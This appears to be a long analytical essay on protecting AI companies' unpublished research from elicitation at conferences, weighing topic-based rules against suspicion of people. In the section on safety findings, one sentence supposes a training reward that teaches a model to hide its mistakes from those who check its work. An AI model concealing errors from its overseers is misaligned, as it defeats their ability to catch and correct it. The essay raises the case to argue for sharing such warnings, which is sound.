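The table matches one of the FBI's deflections to each of the four main techniques. The remarks and replies are invented.

| Technique | The collector's remark | Deflection | What she could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | "I hear you're the reason it handles long documents so well." | Change the subject | "Thanks, that's kind. Have you seen anything good in the poster hall?" |
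| Deliberate false statement | "It's a pity that models trained on other models' text always collapse." | Answer with a question | "People argue about that a lot. Which papers have you read on it?" |
| Quid pro quo | "We lost a tenth of our chip time to faults. Are you doing any better?" | Say you can't discuss it | "That sounds like a rough few months. I can't talk about our runs, though." |
| Bracketing | "I'd guess 20 to 40 trillion tokens." | Refer to public sources | "If it isn't in the model's published report, I leave the guessing to other people." |

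Each reply is friendly enough not to offend an honest stranger, and she can use the same words whether his guess is right or wrong. If he tries again, she can repeat herself or go and get some food.

A false statement is the hardest of the four to leave alone. She can accept a compliment with a "thank you", and she can decline to trade secrets or comment on a number, but a false statement contains no request to decline. If she stays silent, she seems to agree with a mistake in her own field, perhaps in front of a student who will believe it. Correcting mistakes is also part of her job, and she has probably been doing it since graduate school.

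Staying silent has an even bigger downside when the mistake is about her own company. If a man says in front of job candidates that he has heard its last training run failed, she has good reason to want to correct him.

One workable rule is to correct people only with published evidence. Before correcting someone's mistake, a researcher can ask herself whether she could send him a link to what she is about to say. If so, she can tell him about the paper and enjoy the argument; otherwise, she has to let the mistake stand. Her choice of paper may still suggest which side her team's experiments favour, but that reveals far less than saying what proportion of human text her team settled on.

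Training should cover correct guesses as well as errors, since true claims worked better than false ones in the Scharff experiments.

### What AI companies teach

OpenAI gives its staff security briefings about foreign spies, and public descriptions of them mostly concern seduction. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes briefings that use historical cases of Russian attempts to recruit diplomats. In one scenario, operatives sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried other women and men. *Presse* (2026), from the German news agency dpa-AFX, also mentions a newspaper report that OpenAI warns employees about sexual approaches, but this may be the same Wall Street Journal article.

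Stories about seduction over champagne are useful in a briefing because they are easy to remember. But a researcher at NeurIPS is much more likely to meet someone who wants to discuss data mixtures, and people who expect spies to be seductive may not be wary of an ordinary-looking attendee with technical questions.

The Korea Daily also reports that security rules at leading AI companies require workers to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards so that cleaning staff can't leak what is on them. Those rules don't protect against someone drawing out secrets in conversation.

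The companies' own statements are more general. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in protecting itself against insiders, criminals and foreign states (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, republished by AsiaOne, 2026). Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). Neither statement mentions training staff to handle conversation.

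Anthropic says in its stock market filing that people seeking jobs under false identities have targeted it and will continue to. Even an applicant who isn't hired can learn about a team's work, because interviewers describe it to attract good candidates. Interviewers therefore need prepared answers at least as much as conference speakers do.

Employees who can see more of a company's work have more to keep secret. According to AsiaOne, former OpenAI staff complained that anyone with access to the company's code could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. Futurism reports that the company has also limited where staff may discuss sensitive work.

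### Hiring from the intelligence services

AI companies have been hiring counterintelligence staff quickly. Ma reports figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks workforce data:

| Company | Hired in 2024 | Hired in 2025 | Hired in 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

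Anthropic and OpenAI each hired more than twice as many people in the first ten and a half months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Most salaries at such companies are between $200,000 and $500,000. At those rates, the 71 people hired in 2026 would cost the three companies about $14 million to $36 million a year. That is a modest sum if Dario Amodei is right that a single algorithmic secret can be worth $100 million.

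The figures count people hired, not the number now employed, and they don't show how many of the new staff teach. The advertised jobs suggest that many don't. OpenAI was looking for a security investigator, and Anthropic for an engineer to work on threat intelligence. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. Someone in such a role might notice an employee copying files but couldn't overhear her at a party.

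OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, so the company presumably knows the bureau's advice on elicitation. But the public accounts don't describe how long its briefings last, who has to attend, how often they repeat, or whether employees practise deflecting questions or responding to guesses about, for example, training data. The accounts also include no results from the briefings.

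More is known about the training consultants sell to executives. In *Former FBI and CIA operatives explain how CEOs can spot spies* (Sataua, 2026), Peter Warmka, a former CIA officer, says he teaches executives who their company's likely adversaries are, what they want and how they get close to its staff. Much of the training covers foreign travel, including bugged hotel rooms and interpreters who may work for an intelligence service. Warmka says senior executives are vulnerable partly because many think the rules for junior staff don't apply to them.

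Eric O'Neill, a former FBI operative, wants companies to give other people a way to step in when an executive won't listen. This is a good idea for long relationships, in which a colleague may notice the problem first, but it wouldn't help in a ten-minute conversation at a poster.

In *Bodyguards aren't enough* (Tuddenham, 2026), Michael Evanoff, Verkada's security chief, says AI is an emerging industry that hasn't yet built the "security muscle memory" of aerospace and defence. Tuddenham adds that executives need to know before they board a plane what they can and can't disclose. Evanoff's company sells security equipment and Warmka sells courses, so both have an interest in finding the industry unprepared, though they may be right. The term "muscle memory" also implies practice, which a slide presentation doesn't provide.

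### Testing a warning

A Dutch experiment provides some of the best evidence that a warning can work. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015), in *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, sent 31 people to the offices of 118 university employees to ask for their office keys. The visitors followed a script, and half of them used a show of authority. Beforehand, the researchers had given a randomly chosen half of the employees information on the dangers of social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information), what an attempt looks like and how to respond.

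Of the employees who had received the warning, 37% (20 of 54) handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% (40 of 64) of the others. With groups of this size, chance alone could have put the measured difference of about 25 percentage points off by around 17 points in either direction. The warning very probably helped, but its true effect could have been anywhere from slight to very large. The show of authority had no significant effect.

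More than a third of the warned employees still gave a stranger their keys, which suggests that a briefing alone won't solve the problem. Elicitation is also harder to resist than a request for keys, because an employee who is asked for her keys knows what the stranger wants. When a man remarks that six months must have been a long time to wait for a model, she has to notice that he is seeking information before any warning can help her.

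The same group then tested whether a warning protects people against a telephone trick, which is closer to elicitation because the caller relied on a false story. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée and colleagues, 2016), callers told 48 employees that their computers were sending out spam and that downloading a program from a website would fix this. About 46% of those who had received no warning did as the caller said, compared with 9% of those warned a week earlier. But among those warned two weeks earlier, the figure was 55%, so the benefit seemed to have disappeared.

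The 9% was one person out of 11 and the 55% was six out of 11, so the groups were too small to establish the exact rate of decay. The result still suggests an inexpensive precaution. A company that wants its researchers to remember a warning at NeurIPS should probably give it to them in the week before they fly, rather than at an annual course in March.

### When a warning fails

Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017) got the opposite result in *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*. They approached shoppers in a medium-sized Dutch town with a questionnaire that asked for an email address, nine digits from the person's 18-character bank account number and, if they shopped online, what they had last bought and where. Some people first answered questions meant to make them think about online crime (priming). Some received a warning not to disclose personal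 information.

About 79% of the shoppers gave an email address, and about 44% gave the bank digits. About 90% of the online shoppers named the product and the shop. Neither priming nor the warning reduced disclosure, and there were signs that the warning might have increased it.

The researchers measured actual disclosure, which makes the study more relevant than one that asks people what they would do. But the questions were asked openly on paper, so the shoppers could see exactly what the researchers wanted. Dutch people also share their account numbers fairly often to receive payments, and many may not have considered nine digits of theirs a secret. The shoppers were not protecting information for an employer.

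It's unclear why a warning protected keys but not bank details. Perhaps the office workers had learned about a particular kind of visitor, while the shoppers had received only general advice about personal information. Or the shoppers may have trusted the people handing out the questionnaire more because the warning came from them. If so, a host who opens a party by telling guests not to share secrets may make them less careful, because the host seems to have thought about security.

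### The phishing trial

The largest relevant trial, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), tested training against email phishing with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Over eight months, the researchers sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns. When employees clicked on a phishing link, some saw training material straight away, and others, chosen at random, saw only an error page. The training ranged from general tips to an interactive lesson about the email they had just fallen for.

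Employees who had received training failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who hadn't. Employees who had recently completed the mandatory annual security course were no better at avoiding the fake emails than those who had taken it long before.

One reason was that hardly anybody studied the lesson. In most cases people spent a minute or less on the training page, and in about a third they closed it immediately. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they had chosen to finish it and may already have been more careful.

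The subject of the phishing message affected click rates far more than training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about updating an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. If conversation works the same way, a company's losses will depend more on how well the collector chooses a topic than on whether the target has been trained.

The inattention seen in phishing training is probably also a problem in training for conversation, because an engineer who has to sit through a compliance video is likely to be reading her email. The size of the training effect may not carry over, though. A phishing test requires one clear decision, and an employee can inspect the sender's address for as long as she likes. Elicitation is harder to spot because a conversation moves faster and has no address to inspect. On the other hand, a researcher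 may have only a dozen serious conversations at a conference, and she may pay more attention to a live rehearsal than to a web page.

More than half of the hospital's employees had clicked on at least one bad link by the end of the eight months. Repeated exposure would weaken even good training against elicitation. Suppose an untrained researcher has a 10% chance of revealing a particular secret in each conversation about her work, and training cuts this to 5%. Over 20 separate conversations, her chance of revealing it at least once falls from 88% to 64%:

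1 − 0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.88

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Halving the risk in each conversation leaves her more likely than not to give the secret away at some point. The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent and equally risky, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

### Which parts have support

A short, specific warning just before an event has the best support, but that support comes from two small experiments at one Dutch university, neither of which involved talking about technical work. Annual awareness courses have the worst record, at least against phishing.

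Some indirect evidence supports preparing answers in advance. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests of plans in the form "if this happens, I will do that". People who made such a plan were considerably more likely to do what they intended than people who only had the intention. "If anyone guesses a number, I'll say I leave the guessing to other people" is a plan of this kind. Most of this research involves goals like exercising or taking medicine, which nobody is trying to talk the person out of, so the benefit at a party may be smaller.

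Role-play might also help by showing engineers that they can be fooled. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues taught people to recognise advertisements that misused authority, for example by having an actor pose as an expert. The training worked best on participants who had first been shown that such an advertisement had fooled them. Engineers who are given a list of elicitation techniques may assume that they would never fall for one. That would be harder to believe after a colleague had got a harmless secret out of them over coffee and then shown them how.

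The lists of named techniques, which take up most of the official guides, have the least evidence behind them. An engineer who can define bracketing won't necessarily keep quiet when a stranger says "20 to 40 trillion". The experiments on keys, bank details and email don't show whether she would, and neither do the Scharff experiments, in which only the interviewers were trained.

### A trial that would measure disclosure

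A group of AI companies could find out whether training works at a reasonable cost. They would need secrets that matter to the people keeping them but wouldn't hurt anyone if they got out. They could use facts that a company is about to publish, such as the size of a training run that will appear in a report a month after the conference. Until then, the researchers would treat the number as confidential, and some of them would be proud of it.

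Volunteers would agree months ahead that someone might approach them during the year and record the conversation. The organisers would randomly assign them to one of three groups. One would get no extra training, another would get a talk based on the FBI's list, and the third would write their own answers and practise them with a colleague playing the collector. Agreeing to take part is itself a kind of warning, so all three groups would probably be more careful than usual, but the comparison between them would still be fair.

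The collectors would be scientists who know the field and have practised the techniques, and they wouldn't know which group anyone was in. Before and after each conversation, the collector would write down his best range for the number he wanted. The main result would be how far his range had narrowed around the true figure, measured in bits. Two people who also didn't know the groups would listen to the recordings and count any other unpublished facts that came out.

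If half of the untrained researchers give away something useful, the trial would need about 170 people in each group, or roughly 510 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%. If training halved the rate to 25%, about 55 per group would be enough. The collectors should approach some people within a week of the training and others after two months, to find out how quickly the effect wears off. Analyzing the two periods separately would require more people.

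Some of the strangers who approach the volunteers should be ordinary researchers with no interest in the secret. If the trained group also tells these researchers less about its published work, the training has made people less forthcoming in general, and the companies would have to decide whether that is worth it.

Everyone should also take the usual quiz at the end and estimate how much they gave away. The organisers could check the quiz scores and the estimates against the recordings. If people with high quiz scores told the collectors as much as everyone else did, companies could stop using the quiz as evidence that their staff are prepared.

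## How can staff guard secrets without chilling scientific exchange?

An AI company can protect its secrets at a conference by deciding beforehand which facts its staff will not share outside the company, and leaving them free to discuss everything else with anyone. Telling staff to be wary of certain kinds of people works less well, because honest scientists show the same warning signs as people collecting secrets and vastly outnumber them. A few people still deserve extra care, and an overly long list of secrets can also stifle exchange.

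### Why the warning signs mislead

Common elicitation techniques are also a normal part of good scientific conversation. A visitor to a poster might say he enjoyed the paper (flattery), ask how the method behaves on larger models (pressing for specifics), mention a similar result of his own (a quid pro quo) and get one detail wrong (a false statement).

How suspicious a sign should make the researcher depends on how rare elicitation is. Suppose that 1 in 500 conversations about work is elicitation, and that a warning sign, such as unusual interest in details, appears in 80% of those and 20% of the rest. (All the numbers are invented.) Out of 5,000 conversations, 10 are elicitation, and 8 of those show the sign. The other 4,990 are innocent, and 998 of them show it too. The chance that a conversation with the sign is elicitation is therefore:

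8 ÷ (8 + 998) ≈ 0.8%

Seeing the sign makes elicitation four times as likely, but a researcher who treats it as proof will be wrong about 125 times for every time she is right. She will also miss the two collectors who don't show the sign.

Other assumptions give different answers:

| Share of conversations that are elicitation | Sign appears in elicitation | Sign appears in other talk | Chance of elicitation, given the sign |
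|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 80% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 80% | 20% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 50 | 80% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 1 in 500 | 80% | 5% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 500 | 40% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 500 | 40% | 0.5% | 13.8% |

Nobody knows what share of conversations are elicitation, and that share matters a great deal. It could be much higher for a well-known engineer at a party with hand-picked guests than for a student at a poster. The fifth row describes skilled collectors, who hide the sign half the time. The last row is for a rarer sign, such as someone asking for the same number again after two refusals. Even then, about six in seven people who do this are innocent, so a security officer who hears about one should check quietly before accusing anybody.

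Counting several signs helps less than it seems to. Two signs like the one in the first row would raise the chance to 3.1% if they were independent, but a keen doctoral student is likely to show all of them.

A low chance that the listener is collecting secrets doesn't justify revealing one. If a number is worth $1 million to a rival, a 0.8% chance that the listener is a collector makes the expected loss about $8,000. An honest listener who works for a competitor could also use the number or repeat it to someone who could. The researcher can decline to answer in five seconds, and withholding the number from everyone harms nobody's reputation. The low chance is, however, a reason not to shun or report people who ask, because nearly all the harm would fall on innocent people.

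### Rules about people

Some collectors can be identified, and it makes sense to use what security staff know about them. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) was written amid fears that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from American science. The panel, led by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, found that Moscow had given intelligence assignments to some of the people it sent on scientific exchanges, and that some visitors from the Soviet bloc had gone well beyond their agreed fields of study. A laboratory expecting such a visitor had good reason to plan what he would see. Niels Bohr knew who wanted the answers to Yakov Terletsky's questions, so he could prepare for them.

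An AI company might know that a certain consulting firm is a front, or that one man has asked four of its engineers the same question. Competitors' employees also deserve some care because they can use what they hear right away. Export rules make a listener's nationality matter for a few subjects, mainly advanced chips.

Country-specific rules can also protect the traveller. The National Protective Security Authority suggests that British academics consider how well their destination protects academic freedom, and whether people there could misunderstand their research or see it as a threat. It adds that some foreign nationals on a university's staff may be more vulnerable when they travel, and that managers have a duty of care if those colleagues might face duress. An AI company could follow this advice without telling staff to avoid foreigners.

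Nationality is a poor guide to who is collecting, even under assumptions that favour it. Suppose a quarter of the people at a conference come from one country, three-quarters of the collectors do too, and 1 conversation in 500 is elicitation. Out of 2,000 conversations, 500 are with people from that country, of which 3 are elicitation and 497 are not. If a researcher avoids all 500, she loses a quarter of her conversations and still meets the fourth collector, who comes from somewhere else.

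An intelligence service that knew about a rule based on nationality could send someone of a different nationality, or use a front company in another country, like the South Korean firm that recruited chip experts for the Chinese military. So useful rules about people apply to a named person or organisation and are based on evidence of what they did. An engineer can follow "don't take calls from this firm" without guessing anyone's loyalties.

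### Rules about topics

Under a rule about which topics are off limits, a researcher only has to check whether her company keeps a fact secret, and she can do that without judging the person asking. The rule also works when she notices nothing suspicious, and she can give the same friendly reply to a professor, a rival or a spy.

A topic rule may also deny an honest student a useful answer because a collector might have asked the same question. No list can anticipate everything, and researchers may become cautious about subjects near a listed one. The rule also does little about slow recruitment, because the early conversations may be entirely about published work, so a company also needs to consider whom its staff are talking to.

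Corson's panel mostly preferred rules about topics. It recommended no restriction of any kind on university research unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It has direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Getting it would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit.
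- The United States is the only source, or any other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Where research met all four but didn't warrant classification, the panel accepted that a government contract could bar nationals of designated countries from working directly on the project. The university would not have to keep them out of its buildings or courses, or monitor them. The funding agency could also have 60 days to ask for changes to certain manuscripts, but the university would keep the right to publish.

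The last two conditions would make a good test for an AI company's secrets if "rival" replaced "Soviet Union". Many methods would fail it because another lab already uses them or outsiders can learn how they work from an open-weight model.

The panel also examined the government's list of militarily critical technologies, which ran to about 700 pages. Part of it was classified, so some of the people who were supposed to follow it couldn't read it. The panel concluded that the list didn't help decide what scientists could say, and called for drastic cuts to it. A company makes a similar mistake if its confidentiality policy covers "all non-public technical information". Nobody can apply that policy at a poster session, and an engineer who can't tell which facts matter may guard none of them carefully.

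### Openness as American policy

The panel reported a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication were responsible for very little of the technology reaching the Soviet Union. It considered discussions at meetings and personal communications essential parts of science. It also saw much merit in choosing "security by accomplishment" over security by secrecy, meaning that a country can tolerate losing some inventions if it keeps producing new ones.

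Three years later, the Reagan administration turned much of this into policy. *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the agency must classify it, and must decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. The directive allows no other restrictions on conducting or reporting that research, except those required by existing statutes. The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy in a memorandum to military procurement officials (republished in the Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*).

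NSDD-189 covers federally funded research at universities and laboratories, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work, so it doesn't require AI companies to be open. Its procedure is still worth copying. Someone with authority decides early what is secret, using a single clear mechanism, and everyone can discuss the rest.

The panel's reassurance about open talk is harder to apply to AI. The panel worried most about the know-how a visitor gains by working on a project for a long time, which a weekend conference can't provide. But an engineer can pass on some of an AI company's secrets, such as a failed approach, in a few seconds. The directive itself warned that a more significant problem might develop as government, universities and industry worked more closely together.

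### What suspicion has cost

The best evidence on the harms of suspicion comes from the China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice began in 2018 to counter economic espionage by China. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* describes charges against about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, and several failed prosecutions, including that of Gang Chen, a professor at MIT. The department ended the initiative in February 2022.

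Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote that there was "very little, if any evidence" that the China Initiative had found trade secrets reaching China prematurely (Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*). This is an opinion from an editorial, and it fits the university cases better than the corporate ones. In the same period, American prosecutors won a conviction against Xu Yanjun for trying to steal GE's engine secrets.

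Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, studied how scientists of Chinese descent in the United States responded. They surveyed 1,304 of them between December 2021 and March 2022. These are some of the results, as SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports them:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
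| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (grant holders only) | 45% |
| Feared doing research | 42% |
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

About 31% said one reason they felt unsafe was fear that others might report what they said or did to the American or Chinese government. This reason bears most directly on conversation, since a scientist who fears being reported has reason to say less to colleagues as well as to strangers. Faculty in engineering and computer science were among those more likely to fear doing research.

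Xie and colleagues also used authors' surnames and affiliations on published papers to track scientists who left. They counted 900 departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and SCCEI says departures rose by 75% after the initiative began. By 2021, about two-thirds of those who left were moving to mainland China or Hong Kong. If the aim was to keep American expertise out of China, that is a bad result, because a scientist who moves there takes far more knowledge than anyone could draw out of them at a party.

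The initiative was not the only cause. China was also attracting scientists with money and prestige, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period. In the survey, 67% gave government investigations as a reason for feeling unsafe, and 65% gave anti-Asian hate and violence. Without a similar survey from before 2018, nobody can say how much the initiative added. A company briefing that advises wariness of Chinese attendees would presumably do much less damage than a campaign of criminal investigation, but the same people would notice it, and many of them work at AI companies.

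The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, spent six years investigating grant holders' unreported foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* reports that scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences afterwards, and that their publications had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions.

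*Pandora's Box* recounts that Monica Bertagnolli, the NIH director, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers. The director of the Asian American Scholar Forum responded that written policies are more transparent and less prone to racial bias. That is another reason for a written list of topics, because unwritten advice to "be careful who you talk to" leaves each employee to decide who looks suspicious.

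### China's travel limits

China has gone much further by controlling its AI experts' travel. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, officials advised AI executives in March 2025 not to travel to the United States because of concerns about leaks, theft and poaching. By May 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any foreign trip (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026).

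In September, new Chinese border rules took effect that can stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. China's internet regulator said that people with legitimate reasons to travel had nothing to worry about, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that some AI and chip executives' spouses and children also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. In *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, 黃 (2026) writes that the requirement isn't a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted employee's family. The accounts of the approval system rely on anonymous sources.

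China's travel limits may well keep researchers from revealing secrets at events abroad, although the limits are also meant to stop people and companies from moving overseas. But they also keep researchers from learning anything at those events. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists may now have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). If so, some of the people Beijing most wants to keep will leave before they are important enough to need permission to travel.

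The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that Australia and its partners should keep their researchers through better funding and carefully designed safeguards rather than copy these controls. Similarly, a company could ban its engineers from NeurIPS, but some would probably look for an employer that lets them attend.

### What AI companies have stopped publishing

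For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics partly by promising they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in 2024 that leading AI companies had begun asking employees to keep results secret and sometimes to stop publishing papers. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to release research, citing seven of its current and former scientists (The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)).

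The same report describes a six-month embargo on papers the company considers strategic. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper today. That paper introduced the design behind most modern language models, including those built by Google's competitors.

The more recent *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, also notes that "frontier labs are disclosing less". Its *Research and Development* chapter adds that they have stopped reporting how many parameters their models have.

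The literature as a whole looks less gloomy. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that industry funded more than 11% of AI papers in 2020, and that this share has since fallen by 14%, a modest decline that would put it at about 9.5%. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers that came with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. These findings don't contradict the reports from the leading companies, because studies of published papers can't count the methods that companies keep secret.

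Most of this secrecy comes from the companies' decision to keep more to themselves, not from a chilling effect, in which people hold back out of fear. Semafor attributes the change to the commercial race that followed ChatGPT. It is much harder to measure whether employees also talk less at conferences, though Poolside's mixer in San Diego suggests that some companies still want them to talk.

Publishing less makes elicitation harder for staff to resist. If a company publishes the size of its training run, its engineers don't need to guard that number and can answer questions about it by citing the report. Each paper the company holds back gives them more to remember not to say and makes conversations with them more valuable to people seeking its secrets.

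### Safety findings

Some unpublished results ought to reach competitors quickly. Suppose a company discovers that a common way of rewarding a model teaches it to hide its mistakes from the people who check its work. Other companies may be using the same method. If the finding stays secret, their customers bear the risk, and an accident could hurt the whole industry.

Conferences are a natural place to share warnings about failures, because the people who would understand them are already there. But a warning also reveals what the company tried. A collector could use safety as a pretext, since a researcher who would never discuss her training methods with a rival may feel a duty to discuss a danger.

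A researcher can usually warn other developers about a problem without revealing how her company built its model. They need to know what went wrong, under what general conditions, and how to test for it. They seldom need to know how many chips the company used, what its data mixture was, or which product the model was for. When the warning would reveal such details, a senior person at one company should give it directly to a counterpart at the other, under a written agreement, so that it doesn't depend on a chance meeting at a bar.

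Companies should also set a deadline for clearing safety findings, perhaps two working days. An engineer who waits three months for permission will either give up or tell people anyway. A company may lose a small technical advantage this way, but that seems reasonable if the finding could prevent serious harm.

### A policy for conference week

Two short lists would cover most conversations:

| Tell nobody outside | Discuss with anyone |
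|---|---|
| The size, length and cost of unpublished training runs | Anything the company has published |
| What data went into a model, and in what proportions | Other people's published work |
| Which unpublished methods the company uses, or tried and dropped | Textbook explanations and public tools |
| Release dates and what unreleased models can do | Safety findings that the company has cleared |
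| Who leads which unreleased project | Pay, hours and working conditions |

The left-hand list names subjects without answers, so losing a copy would do little harm. "Nobody outside" needs exceptions for business partners under contract and for legally protected disclosures to officials. Each entry should expire after about six months unless someone renews it, because rivals often catch up in that time and a list that only grows will end up like the 700-page one.

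For anything else about the company's unpublished work, employees ask a small group whether they may discuss it. The group should include a researcher as well as a security officer, because someone has to know what is already public. It could aim to reply within 15 minutes with a yes, a no or a suggested wording, and the employee keeps the fact to herself until it does. Its members also have to be awake when employees ask, and 5 pm at this year's NeurIPS in Sydney is 10 pm the previous day in San Francisco.

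The group should keep a record of what it clears and add those answers to the right-hand list, so nobody has to ask again. Someone who reads all the requests may also notice when several harmless answers would together reveal a secret. The same group could keep the short list of people and organisations that call for extra care, with the evidence for each name, which should never be nationality alone.

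The company shouldn't penalise anybody for asking, or for promptly reporting an accidental slip. In the China Initiative survey, 84% of the 445 scientists who intended to avoid federal grants said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. This suggests that when people think an honest mistake could ruin them, many avoid the whole activity. An AI researcher might stay away from conferences or never tell the security team anything. The company can still punish anyone who deliberately sells a secret.

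Even a good policy will make some staff more cautious than they need to be. A company can watch for this by counting how many of its people give talks and present posters each year, and by asking them afterwards whether they avoided any conversations they wanted to have. If the number of talks falls, or if employees of one background stop travelling, the policy is discouraging more scientific exchange than the company intended.

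### Three questions at a poster

Suppose the researcher who worked on long documents is presenting a paper about the order in which a model should read its training data, and three visitors come by.

The first questioner asks why she put short documents before long ones. The paper explains this, so she can answer in as much detail as he likes, draw sketches and debate the alternatives. His badge shows that he works for a direct competitor, but he could have read all of this in the paper.

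The second, a doctoral student, asks whether the researcher's company uses the method in its commercial model. This is on the list of things to tell nobody, so the researcher says, "I can only talk about the models in the paper, but I can show you how the effect changes with size." She would give the same reply if the company didn't use the method. The student has an honest reason to ask, since she is deciding whether to spend a year on the method, and the policy withholds information that would help her decide. The company could partly make up for this by publishing a test of the method on a larger model.

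The third visitor says that his team tried something similar and that their model began inventing quotations from long documents. He asks whether she has seen that. She has, and nobody at her company has published it. He may be worried about his users, or he may be offering a result to get one back. Since the subject is on neither list, she says, "I'd have to check what we can share. Can I email you this afternoon?" He could infer from this answer that there may be something to share, unless she gives the same answer about every unlisted subject.

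She messages the group from the poster hall, and they clear two sentences for her to share. One confirms that long documents can cause invented quotations, and the other describes a simple test for it. The group leaves out how much of the training data was long documents and how her team fixed the problem. She emails him the two sentences, and the company posts them publicly the same day, so if he was a collector, he has learned only what is public.
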